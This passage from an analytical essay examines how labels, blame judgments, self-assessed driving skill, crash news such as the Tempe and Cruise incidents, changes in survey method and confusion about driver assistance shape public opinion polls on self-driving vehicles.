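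A critic can reply that the label does carry information. Footage shows what a car did, but not how likely it was to do something else. Suppose a person believes human drivers overlook a pedestrian once in 10,000 crossings and software does so once in 5,000. That person should rate the same successful crossing as riskier when software is in control. The belief may be wrong, but British Columbia didn't allow self-driving vehicles on public roads at the time, so residents had little experience to correct it. Pedestrians also can't make eye contact with a computer, and some may rely on eye contact to know a driver has seen them.

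This objection is strong for the statement about risk of injury, because that risk includes rare failures, but it is much weaker for comfort. Participants rated how comfortable the pedestrian in the clip felt, and according to the cover story the car had no markings and a driver on board. A pedestrian who couldn't tell that a computer was driving had no reason to feel less comfortable because of it. Yet the average effect was larger for comfort than for safety, although chance could explain the difference. Participants may have answered for themselves instead of for the pedestrian. If so, they misread the item, but the unease they reported still came from the label.

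Researchers could test the fourth premise by telling a random half of participants that the self-driving cars fail exactly as often as human drivers. If those participants still gave lower ratings under the self-driving label, beliefs about failure rates could not fully explain the difference.

Dislike of a company probably doesn't explain the effect, because the cover story attributed the cars to a university. Many participants said they believed the labels because they trusted the researchers, and this trust may also have softened their ratings. The cover story also said the cars had a human on board, and the effect could be larger for an empty car. In the same survey, only 11% agreed with allowing self-driving vehicles to operate without a person in the driver's seat.

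If respondents feel uneasy only because a vehicle is labeled self-driving, reporting that unease is still a correct answer to a question about comfort. The answer becomes misleading when a politician or journalist cites it as evidence of how well the vehicles drive. Pedestrians may well see such labels on the street, because just 8% of respondents would allow the vehicles to operate without clear identification.

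The size of the effect in British Columbia also can't be applied to opinion polls. Participants there could see how the car behaved, so their answers depended less on the label. A respondent who reads "How comfortable would you feel riding in a robotaxi?" sees no behavior and has to answer from the label, beliefs and memories. Prejudice could shift such answers by much more than 0.45 points, and a poll has no human-driven version of the same ride for comparison.

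### Blame after identical crashes

Experiments on blame use the same method with descriptions of crashes. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) showed 206 people in the UK six traffic incidents in words and drawings. Half read that an autonomous computer system was in control, and half that an experienced human was. Both drivers had "an impeccable safety record". Each incident had three endings: a near miss, a crash without injuries and a crash with injuries.

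Participants blamed the computer more than the human in five of the six incidents. The difference appeared after crashes but not near misses. In the sixth incident, pedestrians stepped out from in front of a stopped bus, and participants blamed the human more. The gap in each direction was a little under 0.4 standard deviations.

A general prejudice against computers would not produce this reversal. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people blame a driver for failing at something they expect that driver to do well. In their account, people expect computers to react quickly to sudden danger, and humans to realize that passengers who have just left a bus may cross the road.

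A second experiment with 200 people tested this idea by varying the warning signs. The pedestrian either faced the road and looked both ways before stepping out, or faced away and stepped backward into the road. Participants blamed the human more when the warning signs were clear and the computer more when there were few. The result fits the explanation, but the effect was small (p = 0.032) and needs replication.

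Blame also did not seem to come from a general dislike of the technology. Among the 103 participants who judged the computer, trust in self-driving technology before the experiment had almost no correlation with blame (−0.05 to 0.07), although its correlations with trust in the particular vehicle after the incident were about 0.6. With a group of this size, the experiment could have missed a weak link between earlier trust and blame.

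Members of the same group later studied drivers who cross the center line to avoid a hazard or keep traffic moving. In *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues (2026) found that people blamed a self-driving vehicle more than a human driver for crossing a double solid line, which is illegal in the UK. For crossing a broken line, which was legal, people blamed the vehicle more only in urgent situations, such as when a deer ran into the road. This is consistent with the idea that people expect computers to react faster. But the team had predicted more blame for the vehicle in every situation and used the blame ratings themselves to sort the situations by urgency, so a new sample would make a fairer test.

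The pattern can change when a human and a computer share the driving. Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle’s Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021) reports that people blame the automation and its manufacturer more than the human. A study's wording can distort such comparisons. Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that a study by Liu and Du described the cause as a "malfunction" when the automation was at fault but as "inattentiveness" when the driver was.

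In the three studies reported in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), however, participants often blamed machine drivers about as much as human drivers in the same role. A later paper from that project found that people blame the human more when both the human and the machine make mistakes. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's statement *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, institute researcher Iyad Rahwan warned that the public might therefore underreact to faults in the technology. These findings concern shared control, so they don't contradict experiments on vehicles that do all the driving.

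Zhai, in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, found that people hold the occupants of a driverless car more responsible for a crash than the passengers of an ordinary taxi. Participants expected the occupants to foresee what could happen if they used such a car, but did not think they had more control over the driving than taxi passengers did.

### Judges and the price of an injury

Blaming a self-driving vehicle's company more than a human driver may be reasonable if the company had years to prepare for a situation that the human faced for one second. The amount of compensation for an injury is a clearer test of prejudice, because a broken leg harms the victim equally whoever was driving.

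In the first of two experiments with American judges, the judges assigned more fault to a self-driving vehicle than to a human-driven one. In the second, the pedestrian was blameless and the judges only had to set the compensation. They awarded an average of $340,000 when a self-driving vehicle had caused the injury and $243,000 when a human driver had caused the same injury. The first figure is 40% higher, and both come from the researchers' summary on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The researchers accept that the extra fault might be reasonable, but not the extra compensation. A few very large awards can raise an average considerably, so the typical difference may be smaller.

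The fourth premise is easier to defend here than in the clip experiment, because a software failure rate doesn't affect how much an existing injury hurts. The higher awards could still have causes other than the missing driver. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, the researchers' law review article, discusses several. One is anti-corporate bias, the tendency of mock jurors to award more against a company than against an individual for the same injury. Another is betrayal aversion, a stronger reaction to harm from something meant to protect people. In one experiment, students awarded higher punitive damages for a fire caused by a faulty fire alarm than for one caused by a faulty refrigerator. A third is algorithm aversion, the tendency to lose faith in a computer faster than in a human after similar mistakes.

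Anti-corporate bias would be a prejudice against companies, not against driverless vehicles. To rule it out, a study has to compare the driverless vehicle with a human driver who works for an equally large company. Betrayal aversion predicts that awards will rise with the safety a company promises, so a firm that advertises its vehicles as nearly crash-free could face harsher judgments after a crash.

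A much larger experiment may help separate some of these explanations. Between December 2025 and March 2026, Cho and colleagues asked 6,200 South Koreans to judge descriptions of nighttime crashes (*Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, 2025). The descriptions varied whether a human or a computer was driving, whether the self-driving vehicle had the latest safety equipment, and whether it avoided crashes better than human drivers or only as well. Participants divided the fault and separately set compensation for pain and suffering.

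The study's registration contains the design but no results. If participants blame the vehicle more even when its abilities equal a human's, higher expectations can't fully explain the difference. However, most participants judge both kinds of driver, so some may guess the study's purpose and try to appear consistent.

### Drivers who think they are better than average

People may also resist self-driving vehicles because they overrate their own driving. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Nees in which most respondents rated their own driving as above average. The paper concludes that the argument that the vehicles are "safer than the average human driver" fails because most people don't see themselves as average. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin similarly argued in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human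 Carnage* (2026) that people compare the vehicles with an idealized version of themselves.

Suppose a driver believes their crash risk is 30% below average. A self-driving vehicle whose risk is 20% below average then seems about 14% more dangerous than their own driving (0.80 ÷ 0.70). This reasoning is sound given the driver's belief, so any mistake is in their estimate of their own risk, not in a prejudice against computers. The same person should also be reluctant to ride with an average human driver.

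A majority of drivers can be right that they are better than average. If 80 of 100 drivers have no crashes in five years and the other 20 have one each, the average is 0.2 crashes and 80 drivers are better than that. But no more than half can be better than the median driver, the one in the middle of the ranking. Drivers also have different ideas of skill, so a cautious driver and a quick one can each think they are the better driver by their own standard.

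Drivers' overrating of their own skill explains less of their belief that they are safer than a self-driving vehicle as the vehicles improve. Slotkin quotes Waymo's figure of 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers over more than 220 million miles. A driver would need to be about 17 times safer than average to match that. Few people can think they are that safe, so those who consider themselves safer than a Waymo probably doubt the figure, don't know it or don't think it applies to their own roads.

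Polls that compare a driverless car with both the respondent's own driving and an average person's can show how much it matters that people overrate their own driving. If overrating were the main obstacle, far fewer people should rate the driverless car as safer when the comparison is with their own driving. In YouGov's May 2026 survey of Americans, 8% rated it safer than their own driving and 7% rated it safer than an average person's. Both shares were so low that there was little room for a difference, but most respondents preferred a human driver even when the comparison didn't involve their own driving. Overrating can't explain the lower ratings in British Columbia either, because participants there compared two other drivers rather than rating their own driving.

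## Current events

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving vehicle. Federal investigators later found that the safety operator on board had been looking at her phone. In a survey by the motoring organization AAA about three weeks after the crash, 73% of US drivers said they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, up from 63% in late 2017 (*American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips*, 2018).

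Bedekar warns that current events, as well as prejudice, can bias survey answers. But people who become more afraid of self-driving vehicles after a death may have learned something true about them, and a survey that records the change is working as intended.

### When a change of opinion is an error

A standard model for rare events shows how far a crash should move a reasonable person. It treats a belief about the death rate as if the person had already seen d deaths in m miles. After one more death in the next n miles,

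new estimate = (d + 1) ÷ (m + n)

Suppose someone expects self-driving vehicles to kill one person per 100 million miles, close to the rate for US traffic as a whole, and is as sure of this as if they had seen one death in 100 million miles. If the vehicles then kill one person in 10 million miles, the estimate should rise to 2 deaths in 110 million miles, or 1.8 per 100 million, an increase of 82%. Someone who expects the same rate but is as sure as if they had seen 10 deaths in a billion miles should raise the estimate by only 9%. Both changes are correct responses to the same crash. In 2018 the vehicles had driven so few miles that a large change of opinion was reasonable. Waymo alone now reports more than 220 million miles, so one more death should change a well-informed person's estimate much less.

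People also need to hear about the miles driven without a crash. If the vehicles in the example went on to drive 220 million miles without another death, the first person's estimate should fall to 2 deaths in 330 million miles, or about 0.6 per 100 million. Uneventful trips rarely make the news, so many people may keep the estimate they reasonably formed after the crash, even as it becomes increasingly inaccurate.

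A person can also judge one vehicle by a crash involving a different kind. A crash in which a driver relied too much on driver assistance is weak evidence about a robotaxi with different sensors and software. A crash involving one company's robotaxi is better evidence about that company than about its competitors.

Unlike an estimate of risk, a person's fear can't be correct or incorrect. A survey of fear taken just after a crash therefore misleads only if a politician or company treats that week's level as the usual one. If they use it that way, it matters how long the crash's effect on fear lasts.

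### AAA's surveys of fear, 2016 to 2025

AAA has asked Americans about riding in self-driving vehicles since 2016, and news stories often present its results as one continuous series. Most of the figures below come from AAA documents, and the rest come from press reports, including Hawkins's *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* for April 2018, The Georgia Sun (2021), and Hope's *AAA Survey Finds Drivers Don’t Trust Self-Driving Vehicles* (2024) for 2023. The last column leaves out people who were unsure.

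| Survey | Method | Sample | Afraid | Unsure | Would trust | Afraid, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | Telephone | – | 75% | – | – | – |
| January 2017 | Telephone | 1,012 | 78% | 4% | 19% | 80% |
| December 2017 | Telephone | 1,004 | 63% | – | – | – |
| April 2018 | Telephone | 1,014 | 73% | 7% | 20% | 78% |
| January 2019 | Telephone | 1,008 | 71% | – | – | – |
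| January 2020 | Mostly online | 1,301 | 60% | 28% | 12% | 83% |
| 2021 | Mostly online | – | 54% | 32% | 14% | 79% |
| 2022 | Mostly online | – | 55% | – | – | – |
| January 2023 | Mostly online | 949 | 68% | 23% | 9% | 88% |
| January 2024 | Mostly online | 1,010 | 66% | 25% | 9% | 88% |
| January 2025 | Mostly online | 888 | 61% | 26% | 13% | 82% |

The 60% for 2020 is 100% minus the shares for the other two answers. Sample sizes up to 2020 count every adult interviewed, while the later ones count only those who qualified for the study.

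The share of drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car in 2016 is often given as 78%, because AAA described its 2017 result as unchanged, as Gajanan (2017) reported in *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds*. But in March 2016 Automotive Fleet reported "three out of four", with 81% of women and 67% of men afraid. Those shares average 74% if half of drivers are women, and women would have to make up 79% of drivers for the total to reach 78%.

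AAA's fact sheets describe the topic of the survey question but don't give its exact wording. AAA (2017) wanted to learn whether drivers were "comfortable with the idea of riding in a self-driving car", whereas AAA (2019) asked whether they feared riding in a "fully self-driving vehicle". If the question changed along with the description, the wording may account for some of the change in answers in the early years.

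### The rise after Tempe

Fear rose ten points between December 2017 and April 2018, which is too much to be chance, since the margin of error for the difference is about five points after allowing for weighting. AAA concluded that the crashes had eroded trust, and its engineering director, Greg Brannon, said any incident was likely to shake it, according to Automotive Fleet's *Crashes Shake Faith in Driverless Vehicles* (2018).

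The size of the effect depends heavily on the December survey, which found the lowest level of fear of any of the telephone surveys. The share of people reporting fear averaged 72% in the three surveys before the crash and also in the two after it. The Tempe crash may have reversed a real decline in fear, or the December result may have been an outlier and April a return to normal.

The share of U.S. drivers who feared self-driving vehicles fell from 78% to 63% during 2017, far more than sampling error would explain, and it fell in both young and old age groups. But *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars* (Korosec, 2018) notes that in the same survey, the share who wanted driver assistance in their next vehicle dropped from 59% to 51%. It would be strange for people to lose much of their fear of self-driving vehicles while also losing interest in the milder technology.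 Something about the survey, such as the order of its questions, may have affected both answers.

AAA called millennials the generation most affected by the crashes, because the share who were afraid rose from 49% to 64%. That share had also fallen the most during 2017, from 73% to 49%. A group with an unusually low result in one survey tends to show a large rise in the next, even without any news. If each survey included about 250 millennials, which is a guess, the margin of error on their 15-point rise would be around nine points, so their rise may not differ from the ten-point rise among all drivers.

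Another pair of figures shows a much larger rise, but it is not evidence of a larger effect from the Tempe crash because the questions differed. In December 2017, 46% of drivers said they would feel less safe sharing the road with a self-driving vehicle. In April 2018 the figure was 63%, but that question was about sharing the road while walking or cycling. People have good reason to feel more exposed on foot than in a car, with or without the crash.

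In March 2019, AAA described the same new survey result in two ways. In its release, *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019), AAA compared the 71% who were afraid with the 63% in December 2017, before the crash, and concluded that attitudes had "not rebounded". In its fact sheet, AAA wrote that feelings had "remained mostly unchanged" over the whole series. Both descriptions fit the numbers, and the choice between them depends on whether December 2017 counts as the normal level.

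### The change of method in 2020

The fall in fear between 2019 and 2020 probably comes from a change in AAA's survey method. In 2020, AAA replaced random telephone calls with a panel that mostly answers online, and it warned in *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020) that the results were not directly comparable with earlier ones. Some readers still compared them, including AASHTO Journal, a publication of the US state transport departments' association, which put the 2020 results next to the 71% from 2019.

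Fear fell by 11 points that year, but trust was also lower than in the last telephone survey with a published figure, at 12% compared with 20%. The share who were unsure rose from 7% to 28%. Telephone interviewers commonly record "don't know" only when a respondent volunteers it, while an online questionnaire can list "unsure" beside the other answers, where people with weak opinions can choose it. Among people who did have a view, 78% were afraid in April 2018 and 79% in 2021, so nearly all of the apparent fall in fear disappears. This assumes that the unsure would have split in the same way as everyone else, which may not be true.

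A second survey supports this explanation. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity that AAA founded, ran its survey online throughout those years. *Public Understanding and Perception of Automated Vehicles, United States, 2018* (2022) found only marginal changes in attitudes between 2018 and 2020. The questions were different, but a real 11-point drop in fear should have had some effect on the answers.

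The exact year of the break is also unclear. A footnote to AAA's *Fear of Self-Driving Cars on the Rise* (2023) warns against comparisons with any year before 2021, which would exclude 2020 from the new series too. Only the results from 2021 onwards can safely be treated as a series.

### The jump in 2023 and the Cruise crash

The clearest real change that AAA has recorded is in that shorter series, where fear rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in January 2023. The method stayed the same, and the rise is about twice the margin of error. Among people with an opinion, the share who were afraid also rose, from 79% in 2021 to 88% in 2023.

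Its cause is less clear. Brannon pointed to crashes in which drivers relied too heavily on existing technology. If he is right, people were judging self-driving vehicles by crashes in cars that only assist the driver. WTOP's *AAA* (2023) presented the result alongside the recall of nearly 363,000 Teslas with the company's "Full Self-Driving" system, but regulators announced the recall in February, after AAA had finished its interviews on January 17, so the announcement could not have affected the answers. Because the survey runs only once a year, almost any bad news from the previous twelve months can be offered as an explanation.

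A crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, should have produced another jump. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because officials said the company had not told them about the dragging, which gave people a reason to distrust the company as well as the car.

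AAA's next survey, in January 2024, found that 66% of respondents were afraid of self-driving vehicles, down two percentage points from the year before. Carey's press release for AAA still had a subtitle about recent incidents raising safety concerns. Autoblog (2024) pointed out that the few people who were no longer afraid had become "unsure" rather than trusting.

The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about eight points to a rise of about four. A lasting ten-point increase in fear, like the one AAA attributed to Tempe, would therefore have shown up unless something else had reduced fear at the same time. A brief increase could have faded before AAA did its interviews, which took place more than three months after the crash, compared with about three weeks after Tempe.

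### From 66% to 61%

AAA's next result, from January 2025, was 61%. F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reported a decline, while the radio station KQAK said fears were similar to the year before.

With simple random samples of 1,010 and 888 drivers, the margin of error for the difference would be 4.3 points, and a five-point fall would just exceed it. But AAA's samples are weighted. It gives margins of 4.1 and 4.4 points for the two surveys, instead of the 3.1 and 3.3 that simple random samples would have. For the difference between them,

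margin of the difference = √(4.1² + 4.4²) = 6.0 points

Published margins of sampling error assume that the true share is 50%. At 66% and 61%, the margin for the difference shrinks slightly, to 5.8 points, which is still larger than the five-point fall. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a fall of 11 points to a rise of one.

AAA's headline figure was the rise in trust from 9% to 13%. Margins of error are smaller for shares near zero, and the 4-point rise slightly exceeds the margin of about 3.8 points. It might not if the unrounded figures were 9.4% and 12.6%. Together, the two results are weak evidence that Americans warmed slightly to self-driving vehicles during 2024.

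### Why the AAA Foundation found the opposite

A newer AAA Foundation study, *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, published in April 2026, seems to contradict this. It analyzed data from about 2,000 drivers a year and found that comfort with fully self-driving taxis had declined, as had comfort with self-driving private cars, rental cars and buses. All these declines were statistically significant.

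The disagreement mostly comes from comparing different years. AAA's reported fall in fear from 66% to 61% covers one year, while the Foundation tested for a trend over seven years. From 2021 to 2025, AAA's surveys show that fear rose from 54% to 61% and trust hardly changed, which fits the Foundation's result. They show a long-term improvement only if the comparison starts before the change of method.

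The surveys also differ in ways that could separate their results even in the same year:

| | AAA | AAA Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Time of year | January | Around July and August |
| Answers | Afraid, unsure, would trust | Comfortable, somewhat comfortable, not comfortable at all |
| Preparation | None reported | A video explaining the levels of automation |
| People analyzed | US drivers | Licensed drivers who reported at least some understanding of automation |

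People with mixed feelings can answer "unsure" in AAA's survey, but in the Foundation's they have to choose a degree of comfort, and "somewhat comfortable" counts as comfortable. The makeup of the Foundation's group may also have changed over time. If more people came to feel they had some understanding of automation, and these newcomers were warier than the enthusiasts who had followed it from the start, average comfort would fall without anyone changing their mind.

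Respondents to the Foundation's item also rated a hypothetical vehicle, a taxi or ride-hailing car with "Level 5" automation, which can drive itself anywhere at any time. Waymo's vehicles are Level 4, so they drive themselves only under some conditions. A person could be comfortable with a Waymo in Phoenix but not with a vehicle that is supposed to handle a mountain road in a snowstorm.

### Did robotaxi incidents cause the decline?

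The Foundation suggests that news coverage may have shaped opinion, and lists incidents in which robotaxis passed stopped school buses, drove through active police scenes and made illegal U-turns. Some of the best-known examples came too late to affect its 2025 interviews, which it had finished by about August. Police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo over an illegal U-turn in late September 2025, and the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into Waymo and school buses that October. Earlier incidents, including the Cruise crash, could have affected opinion.

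Comfort with self-driving trains and subways rose over the same period. If people had soured on automation in general, or become more inclined to give negative answers, comfort with trains should have fallen too. The decline therefore seems specific to road vehicles, as expected if bad news about them caused it. But news of robotaxi failures should also have made drivers more worried about malfunctions, and the Foundation found no significant trend in most concerns about the higher levels of automation. Worry had limited room to grow because it was already so common. In 2025, 81% of respondents were very or extremely concerned about malfunctions in a Level 5 vehicle.

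The Foundation also had answers from 316 drivers who took part both in 2019 or 2020 and in 2024 or 2025. They chose the level of automation they would be most comfortable owning. The published percentages can be turned back into numbers of people:

| Preferred level | First answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings or help with one task (Levels 0 and 1) | 63 | 71 |
| Steering and speed, with the driver in charge (Level 2) | 76 | 100 |
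| Drives itself but may ask the driver to take over (Level 3) | 70 | 65 |
| Drives itself, in some or all conditions (Levels 4 and 5) | 107 | 80 |

The share of drivers who preferred a self-driving vehicle fell from 34% to 25%. Random error would move about as many people into that group as out of it, but 54 left and only 27 joined. A difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. These drivers don't represent the country, and they were about five years older the second time, which matters a little because older drivers prefer Level 2. But the same people answered the same question both times, so a change in method or in the kind of respondent can't explain the shift.

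Respondents may have turned away from self-driving vehicles because of news of crashes, or they may have come to prefer Level 2 driver assistance simply because they had bought a car with it and liked it.

More recent coverage is more positive. On October 1, 2026, *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) reported that Americans may be warming up to self-driving cars. Openness to a ride can rise even while opinion worsens, as YouGov found for Waymo. Robotaxis had also reached more cities by October. About one in fourteen US adults had taken a ride by early 2026, according to the TBD National Center, so opinion now depends on experience as well as news.

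### A lasting update or a passing effect

A crash can change opinion in two ways at once. Part of the change may last because people have revised what they believe, and part may fade as the crash slips from memory. If the fading part halves at regular intervals,

change after t weeks = lasting part + passing part × ½^(t ÷ half-life)

If a crash raised fear by ten points that day, with four points lasting and six fading with a half-life of three weeks, fear would still be seven points higher after three weeks and four points higher after ten months. A poll taken in the first week would show an increase more than twice as large as the lasting one.

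The formula has three unknowns, but AAA measured fear only twice in the year after the Tempe crash. It was 73% after about three weeks and 71% after ten months. The two-point difference has a margin of error of about five points, so fear may not have faded at all after April, or it may have fallen by as much as seven points. Any fading before April can't be measured from these surveys. If December 2017 is taken as the normal level, fear was still 3 to 13 points above it in January 2019.

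Even that part may not reflect a lasting change in belief. Journalists kept covering the Tempe crash during 2018 as investigators published their findings, and they reported on other crashes too. If each story briefly raised fear, yearly surveys would show steadily high fear, just as they would if beliefs had changed.

The two explanations make different predictions that researchers could test:

| Test | If people revised their beliefs | If the crash was only on their minds |
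|---|---|---|
| Survey again after several quiet weeks | Fear stays higher | Fear returns to its old level |
| Remind people of the crash a year later | Little changes, because they have already counted it | Fear rises again |
| Ask for an estimate of crash risk as well as a feeling | The estimate rises and stays higher | The feeling changes more than the estimate, or both fade |
| Report many miles without a crash | The estimate falls | Fear depends mainly on whether the report mentions crashes |

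In any survey, researchers could easily mention the Tempe crash to a random half of respondents before asking about fear of self-driving vehicles. A large difference between the two groups' answers would mean that answers depend on what people happen to have in mind.

Asking people why they hold their view, and seeing whether they bring up a crash themselves, is more reliable than asking directly whether a crash changed their opinion, as one of the Pittsburgh surveys did about Tempe. Few people remember exactly what they thought a year ago, and someone who is afraid today may assume that the crash is the reason. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety had a chance to use the open-ended approach in 2018, when it surveyed people roughly five months after the Tempe crash and then telephoned 93 of them to ask, for example, why they didn't trust a fully self-driving vehicle to avoid a crash.

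### Surveys in progress when a crash happens

A survey already under way when a crash happens comes close to an experiment, because some people answer before the news and others after it, and nobody chose when to answer because of the crash. The estimated effect of the crash is the average answer after it minus the average answer before it.

Measuring a crash's effect by comparing answers given before and after it requires a large survey that runs for weeks. AAA finishes its interviews in three to six days, so a crash is unlikely to happen during them. In 2026, researchers at the University of Southern California questioned 1,280 Los Angeles County residents over more than eleven weeks. If a crash had divided that sample in half, the margin of error for its effect would have been about 5.5 percentage points, small enough to detect a change like the one after the Tempe crash but not a much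 smaller one. The TBD National Center surveyed 8,567 adults in February and March, and an even split would have given a margin of 2.1 points. If only the last tenth had answered after the crash, the margin would have been 3.5 points. Weighting the answers would widen all of these margins.

The method assumes that early and late respondents are otherwise alike, and they often aren't. People who answer only after two reminders may be busier, younger or less interested in technology. If late respondents are always four points more afraid, a crash in the middle of the survey will appear to have a four-point effect even if nobody heard about it. Researchers can correct for this with an ordinary year of the same survey:

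effect = (late − early, in the year of the crash) − (late − early, in the ordinary year)

They can also pick a date when nothing happened and check that the same calculation gives an effect close to zero.

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, in Los Angeles County, causing minor injuries. The Los Angeles survey began four weeks later, and most residents were skeptical of the safety of robotaxis, as MyNewsLA reports. Everyone in that round answered after the crash, so the results can't show how skeptical they would have been without it.

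### Experiments with news stories

Researchers can study the effect of crash news without waiting for a crash by showing a news story to randomly chosen respondents and not to others. They can also vary the story, which real events don't allow. The Santa Monica crash would suit this well. Waymo said its vehicle braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, and that according to its model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. One group could read only that a robotaxi had hit a child near a school, a second could also read about the braking, and a third could read about both the braking and the comparison with a human driver. A fourth group would read an unrelated story.

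If every group that read about the crash became equally afraid, their fear would have little to do with how well the vehicle drove. If the comparison with a human driver removed the increase in fear, people would be weighing the evidence they were given, including a claim from a company with an interest in the answer. Another version could attribute the comparison to an independent investigator.

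The result would not be the effect of the crash on the country, because everyone in such a group reads the story and many people never see the real one:

change in the population = change among people who see the story × share who see it

If a story makes readers 12 points more afraid and 40% of people see it, the national figure will rise by only about five points. Experiments that use a famous crash underestimate its effect because most of the comparison group already know about it. Using an invented crash avoids this problem, but researchers have to tell participants afterwards that it never happened.

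Participants usually answer a minute after reading a news story, when any temporary effect is strongest. To measure a lasting effect, researchers have to question the same people again weeks later, ideally without mentioning the story, which makes the study expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect that remains after a month, they need about 1,600 people in each group at the second interview. If a third of participants drop out between interviews, the study has to start with about 2,400 in each group.

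## Misunderstood questions and answer scales

Someone with no prejudice and no recent crash in mind can still give a misleading answer. They may picture the wrong vehicle, such as a Tesla whose driver has to watch the road, or read the question differently from the person who wrote it. They may also use the answer scale in a personal way, such as never ticking the extremes, or tick an answer despite having no view.

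### Driver assistance mistaken for self-driving

In the same January 2023 survey that found a jump in fear, AAA also asked drivers about the cars they could buy. Nearly one in ten wrongly believed they could buy a car that drives itself while they sleep, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* (2023). Twenty-two percent expected driver assistance with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to drive the car without supervision. With 949 drivers surveyed, the margins of error for these two figures are about 2.6 and 3.6 points.

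In 2024, AAA found that four in ten drivers either thought they could buy a car that drives itself while they sleep or were unsure, as Michigan Business Network's *Recent incidents involving autonomous vehicles strike safety concerns among the public* reports. Unlike the earlier figure, this one includes people who didn't know, so it doesn't mean that confusion had quadrupled.

The market research company J.D. Power tests understanding more directly, in a survey of US vehicle owners that it runs with researchers at MIT. Respondents choose which of seven definitions comes closest to "fully automated, self-driving" vehicles. Boor, Rizk and colleagues (2024), in *Riding into the Future*, give the results:

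| Definition (shortened) | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The system does all the driving in all situations | 24% | 27% |
| It does all the driving in some situations, and the driver never has to take over | 14% | 16% |
| It does most of the driving in some situations but might ask the driver to take over | 21% | 20% |
| It helps with speed and steering; hands can be off the wheel but eyes must be on the road | 20% | 16% |
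| It helps with speed and steering; hands must be on the wheel | 13% | 12% |
| It helps with speed or steering, but not both | 3% | 3% |
| The driver does all the driving | 4% | 6% |

J.D. Power counts the top two definitions as correct, so 43% of respondents were right in 2024. Random guessing would be right 29% of the time.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called an earlier version of this test a nonsense question in Streetsblog's *We're Using The Wrong Tools To Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021). J.D. Power had graded the answers against an engineering standard, but that standard rejects the term "self-driving" and reserves "full" automation for systems that work everywhere. Under it, the second definition in the table is wrong, and only 27% of respondents answered correctly in 2024. A respondent who pictured a Waymo, which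 drives itself only under some conditions, would be marked wrong.

Koopman's objection is a strong argument against the pass mark, but it doesn't explain why 31% chose one of the three definitions of driver assistance. Those answers are wrong in everyday English too, so 31% is a better estimate of how many people confuse the two technologies than the 57% whom J.D. Power marked wrong.

Boor, Rizk and colleagues (2022), in *J.D. Power 2022 U.S. Mobility Confidence Index (MCI) Study*, found that people who said they knew more about self-driving vehicles were less likely to define them correctly. Some of them may have described the driver assistance in their own cars.

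People did much better when J.D. Power reversed the task. In the 2022 survey, respondents read a description of a vehicle that does all the driving for an entire trip, with nobody available to take over, and chose a name for it. At least 70% picked one of "full self-driving", "full automation", "driverless", "self-driving" or "autonomous". Boor and colleagues stressed that no single name stood out, but those five mean much the same to most people. The reversed task is easier because more of the options count as correct, but the results still suggest that pollsters should describe the vehicle rather than rely on its name.

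### How much the confusion could change a comfort score

If some respondents picture driver assistance,

reported comfort = share picturing self-driving × comfort with self-driving + share picturing assistance × comfort with assistance

In J.D. Power's 2022 survey, 12% of owners were comfortable with full self-driving, and 67% were comfortable with at least driver assistance. If 31% of respondents had driver assistance in mind when asked about full self-driving, the measured share would be 29% (0.69 × 12% + 0.31 × 67%), more than double the true 12%.

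That is a worst case, and later results suggest the real effect is smaller. According to J.D. Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), the share of respondents who defined the vehicles correctly rose from 43% in 2024 to 58% in April 2026. If those 15 points came from people who had pictured driver assistance, comfort should have dropped by about eight points. But the company's index, which averages seven ratings of comfort and intention to buy, stayed at 39 out of 100. Either something else raised comfort by a similar amount, or many people who fail the definition test still imagine a car driving itself when they rate their comfort.

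### Rides that people may not have taken

People who think driver assistance is self-driving may also report self-driving rides they never took, but clear evidence of this is scarce. In a 2021 poll, 21% said they had ridden in a car with Level 2 driver assistance switched on. This seemed high to Tech Brew (2021), which suspected that respondents were confused. The figure is plausible, though, since 26% of the owners in J.D. Power's 2022 survey said they used active driving assistance.

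Claims to have ridden in a self-driving vehicle are easier to check, because few places had such vehicles. In early 2022, Tennant, Stares and colleagues surveyed 152 residents of Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, for *Driverless Futures?* (2022). Companies had been running self-driving vehicles there for several years, yet only three respondents (2%) had used one. If 8% of a national sample had claimed a ride at that time, many of the claims would have been false.

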